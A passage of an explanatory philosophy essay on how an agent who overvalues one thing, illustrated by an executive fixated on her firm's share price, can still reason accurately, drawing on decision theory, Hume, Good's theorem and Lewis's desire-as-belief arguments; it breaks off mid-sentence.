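# Compartmentalised belief: how an agent can overvalue one thing and still reason well about it

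## What is puzzling about an agent who overvalues one thing?

An agent's beliefs are compartmentalised when it uses some knowledge, or some habit of good reasoning, in one part of life but not in another. An entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, gives the example of a religious scientist who does not think scientifically outside the lab. Philosophers often call this condition fragmentation. In *The fragmented mind*, Borgoni, Kindermann and Onofri describe fragmentation as the thesis that a person's beliefs divide into several sub-states, which need not form one consistent system. The idea bears on an old question about people who are foolish about a subject they know well.

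The head of a listed company might give its share price ten times the weight it deserves. To raise the price a little before the annual meeting, she would delay repairs to a plant and lay off people she would have to rehire in spring. Yet she could still be the firm's best forecaster of the price, knowing what a missed earnings target will do to it, which rumours will move it, and roughly how long each effect will last. Her beliefs about the share price would then be among her most accurate, though they are the ones we would expect to suffer most if overvaluing something impaired reasoning.

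### Wanting, believing and choosing

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something the agent wants because it leads to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the parallel distinction among goods by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them, but eventually the answer has to be "it just is". An ordinary executive asked the same questions about the share price would talk about the cost of raising money, then about what the firm could build with the money, and would probably end up at somebody's livelihood. The executive in the example would answer the first question by saying that she just wants the price high.

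English hides the difference, because it uses the word "want" for both. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* makes it visible with a small calculation. A man's sister has pneumonia, and he wants to give her penicillin. Write down a utility for each outcome, that is, a number for how much he values it: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies. Then write down his credences, his degrees of belief as probabilities between 0 and 1. He gives her a 0.9 chance of living with the drug and 0.3 without it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

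$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Giving the drug has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected value of 0.3, so he gives it. If we swap the two credences, he thinks the drug will probably kill her. He loves his sister exactly as before, but now he will fight to keep the penicillin away from her. Changing his beliefs about what the drug does changes its instrumental value without changing the value of her life.

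The theory has three parts: a utility function, a probability function, and a rule for combining them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022). Utilities have no absolute size, since multiplying all of an agent's utilities by four and adding one to each leaves the preferences they represent unchanged (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015). "Ten times too much" must therefore describe the rate at which the executive trades the price against other things, because it cannot describe how intensely she feels about the price alone. If a better-balanced executive would accept some harm to the staff only for a ten-point rise in the price, she accepts the same harm for a rise of about one point.

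Two kinds of rationality go with the two kinds of input. Epistemic rationality is fitting one's beliefs to the evidence, and instrumental rationality is choosing means that fit one's ends and beliefs. (*What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, describes them as making beliefs more accurate and achieving one's values.) An agent can fail at one and not the other, as two cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) show. In the first, someone wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that, unknown to her, contains petrol. Her choice fits her beliefs, but one of those beliefs is false. In the second, a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. His choice also fits his beliefs, and his belief about the button is true, so any mistake must be in his end.

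The executive's case is a much milder version of the madman's. Decision theory alone gives no grounds for criticizing either of them. "Value" in decision theory means value according to the agent, and the theory doesn't address which desires are appropriate.

### Too much by what standard?

A moral realist holds that some things are better than others whatever anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, the standard for how much to value something is how good it really is. Pettigrove (2022), in *What Virtue Adds to Value*, calls the usual form of this standard the proportionality principle, and traces it through several philosophers before attacking it. In Thomas Hurka's version, which is the most exact, if one thing is *n* times as good in itself as another, one should love it *n* times as intensely, and loving it any more or less than that is itself a small evil.

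That rule is awkward to apply to a share price, because a share price is a number and it is hard to see what is good about it in itself. If it has no value in itself, multiplying that value by ten still gives zero. The weight the price "deserves" must therefore come from its effects on the pensions that hold the shares and on what the firm pays to raise money. The executive gives the price ten times that weight, and she would go on doing so if the effects stopped. Hurka (1997), in *Self-Interest, Altruism, and Virtue*, calls this vice fetishism. On his account, it is neither good nor bad to love something that has no value either way, but it can be an evil to love it much more than one loves some real good.

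Pettigrove objects that we often admire disproportion. Parents do not love a ten-year-old more than her four-year-old brother just because she reasons and converses better, and we would think less of them if they did. He argues the same about forgiveness and ambition. His example of ambition is Joan, who spends a career on medieval Welsh literature because it caught her interest as a student. She could arguably have done worthier things, but her colleagues are still right to honour her. Burgess (2024), in *Virtues and Values, Without Disproportion or Dysfunction*, finds the case against the principle persuasive and adds that the principle assumes there is only one kind of value. If a safe plant and a high share price are good in different ways, there may be no *n* that relates them.

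I don't think any of this rescues the executive, though it should make one suspicious of the figure ten.

Joan's devotion deprives nobody else of anything they had a claim to, whereas the executive's eliminates jobs and leaves people working in a poorly maintained plant.

An anti-realist denies that there are facts about value independent of what anyone cares about, and so has to find the standard inside the agent. The usual candidate is the agent's considered values, meaning what she would want if she knew the facts and had thought them through. The encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality describes a smoker who fails by their own standard, because their strongest desire is for health but they reach for a cigarette out of habit. The executive may be failing in the same way, since after a quiet month away from the office she might be appalled at what she had given up for a few points.

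But reflection might not change her mind. If the executive thinks it all through and still wants the price above everything, the anti-realist can no longer say she is mistaken, while the realist thinks she is as mistaken as before. G. E. Moore made a related argument against the proposal that "good" just means "what we desire to desire". He argued that the two can't mean the same, because one can always sensibly ask whether what we desire to desire is good. Philosophers still dispute the argument. The choice of standard also affects what one should expect of a cleverer executive. An anti-realist who calls her value distorted is predicting that enough reflection would turn her against it, while a realist can call it distorted without predicting that.

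### Three meanings of "overvalues"

"She overvalues the share price" can describe a want, a belief about what matters, or a belief about how the world is.

Suppose she simply wants it too much. She might accept every fact anyone put to her, and even agree that the repairs matter more. People talk this way about their enthusiasms; Pettigrove sees nothing paradoxical in "I know it doesn't matter all that much, but I'm fascinated by X". On this reading she has no false belief for evidence to correct. The puzzle is where the mistake is, if there is one, and why knowing better has so little effect on her.

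Suppose instead that she holds a false evaluative belief (a belief that something is good, bad or more important than something else). She believes that the price matters most. Like nearly everyone, she also believes that a death on the factory floor is worse than a bad quarter. The puzzle now is how a capable person can hold both beliefs, and what could show her that the first is false, since no quarterly results could.

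Or suppose the false belief is a factual one, that the price measures what the firm is worth. In that case she may care about the right thing, a sound company, and watch the price only as an indicator of it. Learning that the indicator is unreliable should then end her concern for the price, just as the brother's concern for penicillin ended. But she already knows that a rumour can move the price within hours while the order book and the machines stay the same. This knowledge helps make her good at forecasting, yet she has not used it to correct her belief about what the price measures.

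The three can occur together, and the executive may be unable to tell which she has. Yudkowsky remarks that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of belief, though for most people the first is a means to the second. He suggests using hypothetical questions to separate them, but warns that such questions can mislead. One could ask her what she would want if the price permanently stopped reflecting the health of the firm. If she would choose the firm's health, she valued the price only as a measure of it.

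### Why the combination looks unstable

It seems that a good reasoner should not be able to stay in her condition, because three of her beliefs cannot all be true. She believes that the price measures what the firm is worth, that a false takeover rumour raised the price by eight per cent on Tuesday, and that the firm's worth did not change that day. She needs the last two beliefs for her work, because they are why she expects the price to fall back by Friday.

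She can drop the belief that the price measures worth, which removes the distortion. Or she can keep it and decide that the market had noticed something real, in which case her picture of the firm is wrong and so is her forecast for Friday. W. V. Quine allowed for both outcomes in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that revising one statement forces revisions in others, yet one can hold on to any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere. Logic does not determine which she will do, but it does seem to rule out leaving her beliefs as they are. Because facts bear on one another, a single error should either be refuted or spread to other beliefs, and this should happen sooner in a better reasoner. It seems, then, that an expert forecaster should not be able to keep one large, stable mistake about the thing she forecasts.

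The belief that the price matters most raises the same problem. If the price matters most and an accident at the plant did not change it, it is hard to avoid concluding that the accident mattered little, which she does not believe.

One answer is that values and beliefs about facts are separate parts of a mind. In the penicillin calculation, the utilities and credences are separate entries, so someone who wanted the sister dead could use the same credences as the brother. Similarly, the executive can want the price to rise and believe that Tuesday's rumour was false without contradicting herself. If her trouble is a want, then, she was never inconsistent. This answer has two weaknesses. Some philosophers think that valuing a thing just is believing something about it, and people tend to believe what they would like to be true.

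The other answer is that the executive's beliefs do conflict, but she keeps them in separate compartments. Anna Salamon, in *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* (2010), asks the reader to imagine designing a mind with far too many beliefs, and far too little processing power, to update every belief after each new piece of evidence. The mind has to guess which beliefs the evidence affects, and it will sometimes guess wrong. That is why people who know there are no ghosts still expect something in a haunted house. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes such cases as ones in which information is available for some behaviour-guiding purposes but not others. The executive would then use what she knows about rumours when she forecasts Friday's price, but not when she decides about the repairs.

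These answers lead to different expectations about a more capable executive. If her trouble is a want, more intelligence will improve her forecasts but not change the want. If it is a conflict between compartments, more time and capacity should give her a better chance of noticing it. Even that is uncertain if, as Salamon thinks, some compartments are not accidental. A mind that finds it rewarding to believe it has status, or that its career is the right one, learns to keep out contrary information, and may use a good deal of intelligence to do so.

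## How can an agent with a mistaken goal be right about the means?

If only the executive's goal is mistaken, we should be able to write down one of her decisions and correct the goal without changing any of her beliefs.

Suppose the plant needs a safety overhaul before the annual meeting. If she skips it (act A), she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the share price will rise by 10 points and a 0.3 chance that a scandal about the plant will lower it by 5. She also thinks there is a 0.4 chance that nobody will be hurt and a 0.6 chance that five people will. She treats the scandal and the injuries as independent, which is not very realistic but keeps the sums simple. If she does the overhaul (act B), the price will fall by 2 points, and she expects 0.5 injuries on average.

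A colleague has read the same reports and agrees with all these figures. He thinks one injury is as bad as a five-point fall in the price, and we can assume this is fair. His utility is therefore the change in price minus 5 times the number of injuries. Hers is 10 times the change in price minus 5 times the number of injuries.

| | Expected price change | Expected injuries | Colleague's expected utility | Executive's expected utility |
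|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: skip the overhaul | +5.5 | 3 | 5.5 − 15 = −9.5 | 55 − 15 = 40 |
| B: do the overhaul | −2 | 0.5 | −2 − 2.5 = −4.5 | −20 − 2.5 = −22.5 |

He does the overhaul and she skips it, although the price and injury columns are the same for both and neither has made a mistake in forecasting or arithmetic. A weight of ten is far more than the disagreement requires, since she would skip the overhaul at any weight above about 1.7.

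Leonard Savage built this separation into his version of decision theory in 1954. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he distinguished states, the features of the world that the agent is unsure about and cannot control, from outcomes, the things that matter to her. She has beliefs about states and desires about outcomes. In the example, the scandal might depend on whether a reporter already has a copy of last year's inspection report, and how much the executive cares about the share price doesn't affect whether he has it.

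Under one of Savage's axioms, the size of a prize doesn't affect judgements of likelihood. If the executive would rather bet on the reporter having the document than on rain this Friday when the prize is a box of chocolates, she should make the same choice when the prize is a year's salary. She would violate the axiom if she judged the scandal less likely the more she stood to lose from it. But the axiom only describes a coherent agent, and real people may let their hopes affect their forecasts.

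Immanuel Kant made a similar point about practical knowledge in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He wrote that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing one are equally good, in that each serves its purpose perfectly. He called such instructions imperatives of skill. They contain ordinary knowledge of how things work, so people with opposite purposes can learn it from the same books. Kant added that parents don't know what their children will want in later life, so they teach them skills for all sorts of ends. They commonly neglect their children's judgement about which ends are worth having, and an education like that could have produced the executive.

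### Hume on what reason can criticise

David Hume gave the best-known argument that reason could not have chosen her goal. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion, his word for both desires and emotions.

Hume argued that we use reason to discover relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or relations of cause and effect. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and without some such desire the total would not move him to act. Discovering that one thing causes another affects our conduct only if we already care about one of them. Hume also argued that only an opposing impulse can hold back an impulse. Since reason produces no impulses of its own, it cannot hold back a passion, and so he concluded that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave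 of the passions".

Hume also argued that a passion can't be false. A belief can be, because it is a kind of copy of how things are and may not match them, but a passion doesn't copy anything. He compared being angry to being thirsty, sick or more than five feet tall, which are conditions a person can be in, not claims. He therefore thought a passion could be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he thought the fault was really in the belief. If someone longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and is then convinced that it isn't, the longing stops.

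Neither applies to the executive, because the share price exists and skipping the overhaul will probably raise it. Hume therefore could not call her preference unreasonable. He defended a much odder one when he wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

Hume also explained why such a person might not notice her own passion. Once a passion has become someone's settled principle of action, he observed, it usually causes no agitation, because everything else has given way to it. People easily mistake a calm desire for a conclusion of reason, since neither produces much feeling. After twenty years of watching the share price, the executive may experience her attachment to it as good sense.

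The argument about truth assumes that a desire represents nothing, and philosophers who think that valuing something is a kind of belief reject that assumption. Hume's account of means also has problems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with two cases. In one, from John Broome, a man in a burning hotel wants to live and knows that the window is the only way out, but he sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, yet he is plainly irrational. In the other, a driver who wants to get to Memphis stays on the wrong highway because he has good evidence that it goes there. His choice fits his ends and beliefs, even though his belief about the highway is false.

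Some interpreters conclude that Hume did not think reason requires us even to take the means to our ends. Expected utility theory is more demanding because it requires an agent to prefer the acts that she expects to serve her ends. The executive meets this requirement, unlike the singing man.

### What she has reason to find out

So far the executive and her colleague have had the same information. Their different weights also give them different reasons to look for more.

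The value of information is how much an agent's expected utility rises if she learns a fact before choosing. Suppose the executive can find out in advance whether skipping the overhaul would lead to a scandal. If it would not, skipping is worth 100 − 15 = 85 to her. If it would, skipping is worth −50 − 15 = −65, so she does the overhaul instead, which is worth −22.5. Before she hears the answer, her expected utility is

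$$0.7\times 85+0.3\times(-22.5)=52.75$$

Without the answer it was 40, so the answer is worth 12.75 to her. The answer is worth nothing to her colleague, because he would do the overhaul whatever he heard. Even if he were certain there would be no scandal, skipping the overhaul would be worth 10 − 15 = −5 to him, slightly less than the −4.5 he gets from doing it.

Now suppose that they can find out how many people would be hurt. If nobody would be, the colleague skips the overhaul and gets 5.5. If five people would be, he does the overhaul and gets −4.5. His expected utility is now

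$$0.4\times 5.5+0.6\times(-4.5)=-0.5$$

which is 4 better than before. The executive gains nothing. If she learned that five people would certainly be hurt, skipping would still be worth 55 − 25 = 30 to her, against −22.5 for the overhaul. She would skip it anyway.

Both zeros illustrate a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces the idea back to Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published a version in 1931, and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. For an observation with possible results $e_1, e_2, \ldots$, the inequality at the centre of the proof is

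$$\sum_k P(e_k)\max_a EU(a\mid e_k)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(a\mid e_k)$$

On the left, the agent looks first and then chooses the best act for the result she sees. On the right, she has to choose one act for all the results. Looking cannot lower her expected utility, because she can still do what she would have done without looking. Looking raises it only if some result would change her choice.

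This condition is different from caring about the subject. The executive cares about injuries, and with her weights she would give up half a point on the share price to prevent one. Hume's remark that it can never concern us to know that one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both therefore doesn't apply to her. The forecast is useless to her because no possible result would outweigh what she expects to gain on the price. If she gave the price only twice its proper weight, she would still skip the overhaul, but learning that five people would be hurt would change her mind. The forecast becomes useless to her only when the weight reaches three.

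The figures 12.75 and 4 don't mean that she is three times as curious as he is. Utilities have no absolute size, so her 12.75 could equally be 1.275, and two people's utilities can't be compared without further assumptions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two people rank three holiday destinations in the same order, with Cardiff first, but one would love to go there and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. Rescaling can't turn a positive number into zero, however, and only the difference between zero and a positive number matters here.

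It matters because finding things out usually takes resources. Suppose a study of either the scandal or the injuries would cost the firm one point on its share price. The executive would pay only for the scandal study, and her colleague only for the injury study. After ten years of such decisions, she will know a great deal about what moves the price and he will know a great deal about what hurts people. Her distorted value has given her a reason to become an expert on the price, so it is less surprising than it first seemed that she both overvalues the price and is accurate about it.

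None of this makes her beliefs about injuries false. A credence of 0.6 that five people will be hurt may be exactly right on the evidence she has. Given what she wants, she has no reason to pay for better evidence, or to avoid it when it is free. Many people in experiments do avoid it. *Ignorance by choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of studies in which participants could easily learn how their choices affected other people, reported that 40 per cent avoided learning this. The evidence was consistent with people looking for an excuse to be selfish without thinking worse of themselves. Someone with that motive has a reason to avoid the information, whereas the executive could read the injury forecast and still skip the overhaul.

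The result also depends on the assumption that injuries and scandals are independent, but in a real firm, injured workers talk to reporters. If five injuries always caused a scandal and nothing else did, the injury forecast would be worth 31.5 to the executive, because it would also forecast the share price. However, if she learned that five people would be hurt, she would do the overhaul only if she put the chance of a scandal above 65 per cent. She would therefore have no use for the forecast if the press reported only half of all accidents.

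Good's theorem guarantees a gain only by the agent's own utilities. In the original example, other people benefit too. If the executive learns in advance whether there will be a scandal, she does the overhaul in the three cases out of ten where there would be one, and the expected number of injuries falls from 3 to 2.25. But if she had started out thinking a scandal 80 per cent likely, she would have done the overhaul without further information. Telling her the truth about the reporter would then lead her to skip it in the two cases out of ten where he has nothing, and the expected number of injuries would double, from 0.5 to 1.

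Some philosophers doubt that Good's theorem holds in general. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and examines the assumptions behind the proof. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, also argue that the theorem may be false. They advise making your act depend on the answer to a question, and argue that looking first is rational only as a way of doing that. The example should survive this criticism, since their rule gives the same verdicts on it. The executive's choice would depend on the answer about the scandal but not on the answer about the injuries.

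### Does a bad end give a reason to take the means?

Skipping the overhaul is the correct choice given what the executive wants and believes, but it sounds wrong to say that she therefore ought to skip it.

Philosophers usually discuss this problem in terms of intentions rather than utilities. Someone is means-end incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. If the executive thinks buying back shares would raise the price just as well, she can refuse to skip the overhaul without being incoherent, because she doesn't believe skipping it is necessary. So suppose she intends to raise the price before the meeting and believes that skipping the overhaul is the only way.

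Jonathan Way's entry on instrumental rationality in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* begins with the simplest principle, that if you intend an end and believe a means is necessary for it, you ought to take that means. This is called the narrow-scope reading because the "ought" covers only the means. On this reading, a student who intends to pass a course and believes she can pass only by cheating ought to cheat. Philosophers call this unwelcome consequence bootstrapping. By the same principle, the executive could make it true that she ought to leave the plant unsafe just by deciding to raise the share price.

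Broome and others defend the wide-scope reading, on which the "ought" covers the whole combination. The executive ought not to combine intending the end and believing that the means is necessary with not intending the means. She can satisfy this requirement by skipping the overhaul, but also by giving up her plan for the price, so it no longer follows that she ought to skip the overhaul.

A third way to satisfy the requirement is to stop believing that the means is necessary, and critics of the wide-scope reading object that this should not count as equally good. Suppose the executive cannot bring herself to skip the overhaul or to give up her price target. She could resolve the conflict by persuading herself that investors will reward the firm for its safety record. Her intentions and beliefs would then fit together, but her forecast would no longer be accurate. This would not violate means-end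 coherence. If something is wrong with it, the fault is epistemic, since she has changed her mind about investors without any evidence about them.

A further difficulty arises if she cannot change either her end or her belief. She can then be coherent only by skipping the overhaul. If she ought to be coherent, and ought to do whatever is necessary for what she ought to do, it again follows that she ought to skip it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes a reply by the philosopher Michael Bratman. He thinks that we have a reason to be coherent because we have a reason to govern ourselves, and that a person who cannot revise an end is no longer governing herself in that matter, so she no longer has that reason. One objection is that someone who deliberates carefully about an end, without knowing that she could never give it up, does seem to be governing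 herself, and the executive might well be such a person.

Another approach starts from what people ought to pursue instead of what they intend to pursue. On this view, a reason for an end is also a reason to take the means to it, so a worthless end gives no reason to take the means. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone could improve a college's policy only by killing an old don who opposes every change. Many people would deny that this gives him any reason to kill the don. Others reply that he does have a reason, and that it sounds absurd to mention it only because the reasons against murder are so much stronger.

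The executive's case is easier than the don's because her end has some value. A higher share price is some reason to skip the overhaul. At the colleague's weights, skipping it raises the expected price by 7.5 points but adds 2.5 expected injuries, which count for 12.5, so the reason against skipping it is stronger. At the executive's weights, the same gain counts for 75, so she treats a minor consideration as decisive.

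If reasons only passed from good ends to means, though, it would be hard to explain what is wrong with people who pursue bad ends incompetently. Way describes a man who decides, against his better judgement, to have an affair with his neighbour's wife. He still seems to be under some rational pressure to take the means to that end. The same goes for an executive who sets her heart on a higher price and then forgets to call the investors. We can call her irrational without saying that she had a good reason to call them. The calculation with her weights bears only on whether her attitudes fit together, which is a separate question from whether she has reason to act on them.

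Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, doubts that fitting means to ends explains as much of rational action as philosophers suppose. When someone knocks before entering your room out of respect for your privacy, knocking is itself the act of respecting it, and need not be a means to some further state in which your privacy is respected. Similarly, the colleague may do the overhaul because maintaining the machines is part of looking after the people who work on them for him, without ever having assigned a number to an injury. The formula that subtracts five times the number of injuries would then predict his choice but misdescribe his thinking. It describes the executive much better, because she does want to bring about a higher share price by whatever means will work.

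Aristotle would call the executive's skill cleverness, which he describes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* as the ability to hit whatever target one has set oneself. Cleverness deserves praise when the target is noble, but is "mere smartness" when the target is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and goodness, because only a good person can see what is best. So far, Aristotle could accept the executive's whole calculation. But he also says that wickedness deceives people about the starting-points of action, meaning the ends they reason from. If he is right, the executive's forecasts may all be correct and she is still mistaken about how good a high share price is. Hume thought there was no fact about that for her to get wrong.

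## Is a mistaken value a false belief?

Whether Aristotle or Hume is right about the executive depends on what a desire is.

Modern followers of Hume hold that beliefs represent the world, that desires move people to act, and that either can change without the other. As Baker notes in *The Abductive Case for Humeanism over Quasi-Perceptual Theories of Desire*, a person can therefore want something whether they think it is good, think it is bad or have no opinion about it. On this view, the executive's attachment to the price cannot be false, even if it does a lot of harm and she wishes she were rid of it.

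Yet people sometimes seem to act on a belief about what is good, against everything they want. David Lewis, in *Desire as belief* (1988), imagined a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend, and Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that would be for the best. Lewis, who was defending Hume, replied that you had two desires, a warm one for Neiss's company and a cold one to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires can also move people to act. Similarly, the executive's colleague may feel very little when he orders the safety overhaul, but a Humean can still say that the colleague wants to prevent injuries.

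Anti-Humeans tie desires more closely to beliefs about what is good. Alex Gregory (2022) holds that wanting something just is believing you have a reason to bring it about, so every desire is either correct or incorrect. The executive does have some reason to raise the share price, so on this view her mistake would be believing that reason is ten times as strong as it is.

She might answer that she knows the repairs matter more and just wants the price to rise. Gregory discusses a similar case, in which a woman called Sarah says there are good reasons for her to give to charity but she doesn't want to. He suggests she may mean that she wants *not* to give, in which case she is saying that she also sees reasons against giving. This reading would fit an executive who sees reasons on both sides, but not one who judges the repairs more important and still wants the higher price more.

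To explain the executive's case, Gregory would need a belief that persists after she has rejected it. In an extract from his book *Desire as Belief*, Gregory (2021) describes someone who gives up a Wednesday yoga class after many years and still finds himself thinking on Wednesdays that he has yoga. He lists this as one of four common faults in beliefs. People also form beliefs too quickly, give too much weight to whatever is most noticeable, and believe what they would like to be true. If desires are beliefs, they should have the same faults, and any of the four might explain why evidence has not corrected the executive. For instance, she may give the share price too much weight because she sees it move all day but reads about plant safety only once a quarter.

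McCormack (2023) argues in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* that Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence. If desires were beliefs, we would also be systematically mistaken in treating the two so differently. For example, we ask people who believe a takeover is coming how they know, but we don't usually ask that of people who want one.

A desire could also be mistaken without being a belief. Allan Hazlett argues in *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism* that goodness is to desire what truth is to belief, so wanting something worthless is a kind of inaccuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a related theory, held by Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie, that to desire something is for it to appear good to you, whether or not you believe it is good. The entry also raises a puzzle for all such theories. Rats want to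 get away from cats, but it is doubtful that rats represent anything as good.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Many anti-Humeans claim only that a rational person's desires match their beliefs about what is good. Lewis tried to show that even this is impossible, and he simplified his proof in *Desire as belief II* (1996).

Let A be the proposition that the share price will rise by ten points before the meeting. Lewis wrote Å, pronounced "A halo", for the proposition that it would be good if A were true. If we measure desires on a scale from 0 to 1, the thesis is that a rational agent's desire for A, written V(A), equals her credence in Å:

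$$V(A)=P(\mathring{A})$$

Suppose the executive is unusually doubtful. She gives A and Å a credence of 0.5 each and thinks that neither has any bearing on the other, so her credence is spread evenly over four possibilities.

| | A rise would be good | A rise would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| The price rises | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The price does not rise | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Lewis assumed that learning that A is true should not change how much she desires A. Philosophers call this assumption invariance. If her desire for the rise stays the same when she learns of it, and her desire always equals her credence in Å, then her credence in Å must stay the same too. The thesis therefore requires her to treat Å as independent of A:

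$$P(\mathring{A}\mid A)=P(\mathring{A})$$

The table meets this requirement, since both sides are 1/2.

Suppose an adviser who has seen the company's results, and has also thought hard about ethics, tells her that at least one of A and Å is true, but won't say which. She rules out the bottom right-hand cell, and the other three go up to 1/3 each. A rise would be good in two of those three cells, so her credence in Å goes up to 2/3. But the two cells in the top row are still equally likely, so if the price rises, the chance that this is good is still 1/2.

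Her credences are no longer independent, and the thesis fails as soon as she learns that the price will rise. Her credence in Å then drops from 2/3 to 1/2, but by invariance her desire for the rise stays the same, so it cannot equal her credence in Å both before and after. She has done nothing irrational, because she followed the standard rule for learning, which sets her new credences to her old ones conditional on what she has learned. Lewis concluded that we should keep the rule and give up the thesis. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) argues that loosening the thesis so that desire and belief need only be close or proportional doesn't help, because the two can differ widely in either direction.

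The adviser's message is peculiar, and Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, thinks this is the natural place to resist. One can accept the rule for learning without accepting that every proposition could be all that someone learns.

### How well the argument survives its critics

Critics have objected more to Invariance than to the adviser. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is usually understood as how welcome the news of it would be. Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) that news is less welcome the more one expects it. Suppose that at even odds the executive would score the news of a rise at +4 and the news of no rise at −4. If she becomes 90 per cent sure of the rise, the scores change to +0.8 and −7.2. They are still eight apart, and weighted by their probabilities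 they still average zero. Once she is certain, the news of the rise is worth nothing to her. Learning A therefore changes V(A), and the independence requirement no longer follows.

She still cares about the price when she is sure of it. She ranks the possible outcomes exactly as before, and only the zero point of the scale has moved.

Bradley and Stefánsson nevertheless reject the simple thesis for a different reason. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall off a boat. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain about Bob. Saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one, but your credence that saving both would be good cannot be twice as high, because credences cannot exceed 1. So your credence that something is good cannot measure how good you think it is. Piller, in *Doing What Is Best*, illustrates the same distinction with a telephone. Being sure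 that it works half the time is different from thinking there is an even chance that it works perfectly.

The executive's colleague is also nearly certain that a higher share price would be good, so if the executive has a false belief, it must be about how good it would be.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a thesis that allows for this. Sort the possible worlds by how good they are, and let $G_i$ be the proposition that the world is good to degree $i$. A rational person's desire for A then equals the goodness she expects if A is true:

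$$V(A)=\sum_i i\,P(G_i\mid A)$$

Suppose the colleague thinks a rise is equally likely to leave the world good to degree 1 or degree 3. He then desires the rise to degree 2. If the executive puts the two levels at 10 and 30, she desires it to degree 20, although they agree about every probability and neither doubts that a rise is good. The formula also avoids the problem with the adviser, because its credences are already conditional on A and his message did not change the credences within the top row.

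Broome thought that Humeans and anti-Humeans could both accept this. They would still disagree about what makes a world good, which Humeans think ultimately depends on what people desire. A Humean would say the executive's figures of 10 and 30 only represent her desires, while an anti-Humean would say they can be false. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the formula follows from Jeffrey's definition of desirability once the worlds have been sorted, so it unsurprisingly favours neither side. They add that the sorting has to change as the agent learns, or the formula would bring invariance back.

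Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, offered anti-Humeans three responses to Lewis's proof. One is to use causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about, not by what it would indicate. If directors buy their own firm's shares only when they know it is healthy, news of a purchase is good news about the firm, but the purchase doesn't make the firm healthy. If desire is measured causally, learning A can change the value of A, and the proof fails at its first step. Williams replies that, on the most common formulations, the proof can be rebuilt by considering agents who already know the objective chances. He admits that one formulation blocks the rebuilt proof, but thinks there are separate reasons to reject that formulation. The case of Ann and Bob raises the same problem for the causal version of the simple thesis.

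The other two ways out are to say that Lewis's result applies only to impossibly idealised reasoners, or that decision theory is not equipped to express what anti-Humeans believe. The executive is certainly no ideal reasoner, but a defender of the thesis who takes the second way gives up saying what an ideal one would be like. (In the same paper, Byrne and Hájek also proved a stronger version of Lewis's result.)

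Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but notice that Lewis holds Å fixed while the executive's credences change. Perhaps "good" works a little like "here", so that what she believes when she calls something good depends on her own state of mind. When the adviser speaks, her belief that a rise would be good then becomes a belief in a slightly different proposition, and her credence in that proposition can still match her desire. G. E. Moore discussed a simple theory of this kind, on which "that is good" means "I approve of that".

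The theory Moore discussed makes it hard to call the executive mistaken. She approves of a high share price, so on that theory she speaks the truth when she calls it good. Her colleague, when he denies it, is only reporting that he doesn't approve. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can take a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has formed an attitude badly. That would give the two of them something to argue about, unless the executive decides that she is a different sort of person from her colleague.

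Their version for the word "right" is easier to accept. If the right act is the one that maximises expected goodness by the agent's own credences, then what is right depends on her state of mind even if what is good does not. She could correctly believe that skipping the overhaul is right for her, in this thin sense, and still be wrong about how good a high price is.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, makes the boldest charge, that the proof is unsound. He grants invariance and attacks the table. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that it would be good if H were true, and trivially false that it would be good if H were not. From this, together with the thesis and Jeffrey's definition of desirability, Campbell derives

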